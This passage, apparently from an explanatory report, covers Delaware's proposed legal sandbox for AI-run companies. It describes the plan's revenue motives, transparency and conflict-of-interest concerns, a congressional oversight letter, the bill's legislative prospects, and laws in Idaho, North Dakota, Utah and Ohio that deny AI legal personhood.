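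State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, says it spent much of its time on protecting Delaware residents. The clearest sign of this focus is that the trial excludes the general public.

Money is another motive. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a successful new type of company would help the state's revenue, about a third of which comes from company taxes and fees. The sandbox itself would raise little. At the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to add 1 percent to the more than $2 billion it collects from companies. It would gain more by becoming the usual home for AI-run companies once the trial ended.

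*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that the official who would run the program wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. The draft also exempts applicants' records from the state's public-records law, so the public may learn little about how the program works.

### A letter from Congress

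On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer with concerns that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out.

Comer asked for documents and communications since January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. He set a deadline of 9 November and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Meyer noted that the letter had arrived just before an election and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down. No reply from Delaware seems to be public.

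Comer will soon lose his power to pursue the inquiry, because Democrats won the House in November and take over its committees on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A Democratic chair could continue it. Burns, a Democrat, said that concern about AI isn't partisan, and that federal control of company law could destroy Delaware's incorporation business.

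*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that no legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November. Griffith said in October that the subcommittee had finished its work, but the full AI Commission still had questions and so hadn't sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

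### States that rule out AI personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, natural features and objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. Since 2024, Utah has barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI.

These laws don't clearly conflict with Delaware's plan, because the legal person in an AIC is the company, and the AI only manages it. A Utah court could let an AIC sue over an unpaid bill without treating its agent as a person, although an opponent could argue otherwise by citing Delaware's decision to call the agent a "person" for some purposes.

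Ohio's House Bill 469 conflicts more directly with the Delaware proposal. Introduced in September 2025, it would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The bill lapses at the end of 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends, unless it passes first.

If a state adopted such a ban, its courts would have to decide whether it applied to a Delaware AIC doing business there. Courts usually defer to the state of formation on internal management, which favors the AIC. A company formed in Ohio would have no such defense. If Manfred's company turns out to be an Ohio LLC, the bill would bar Manfred from managing it.
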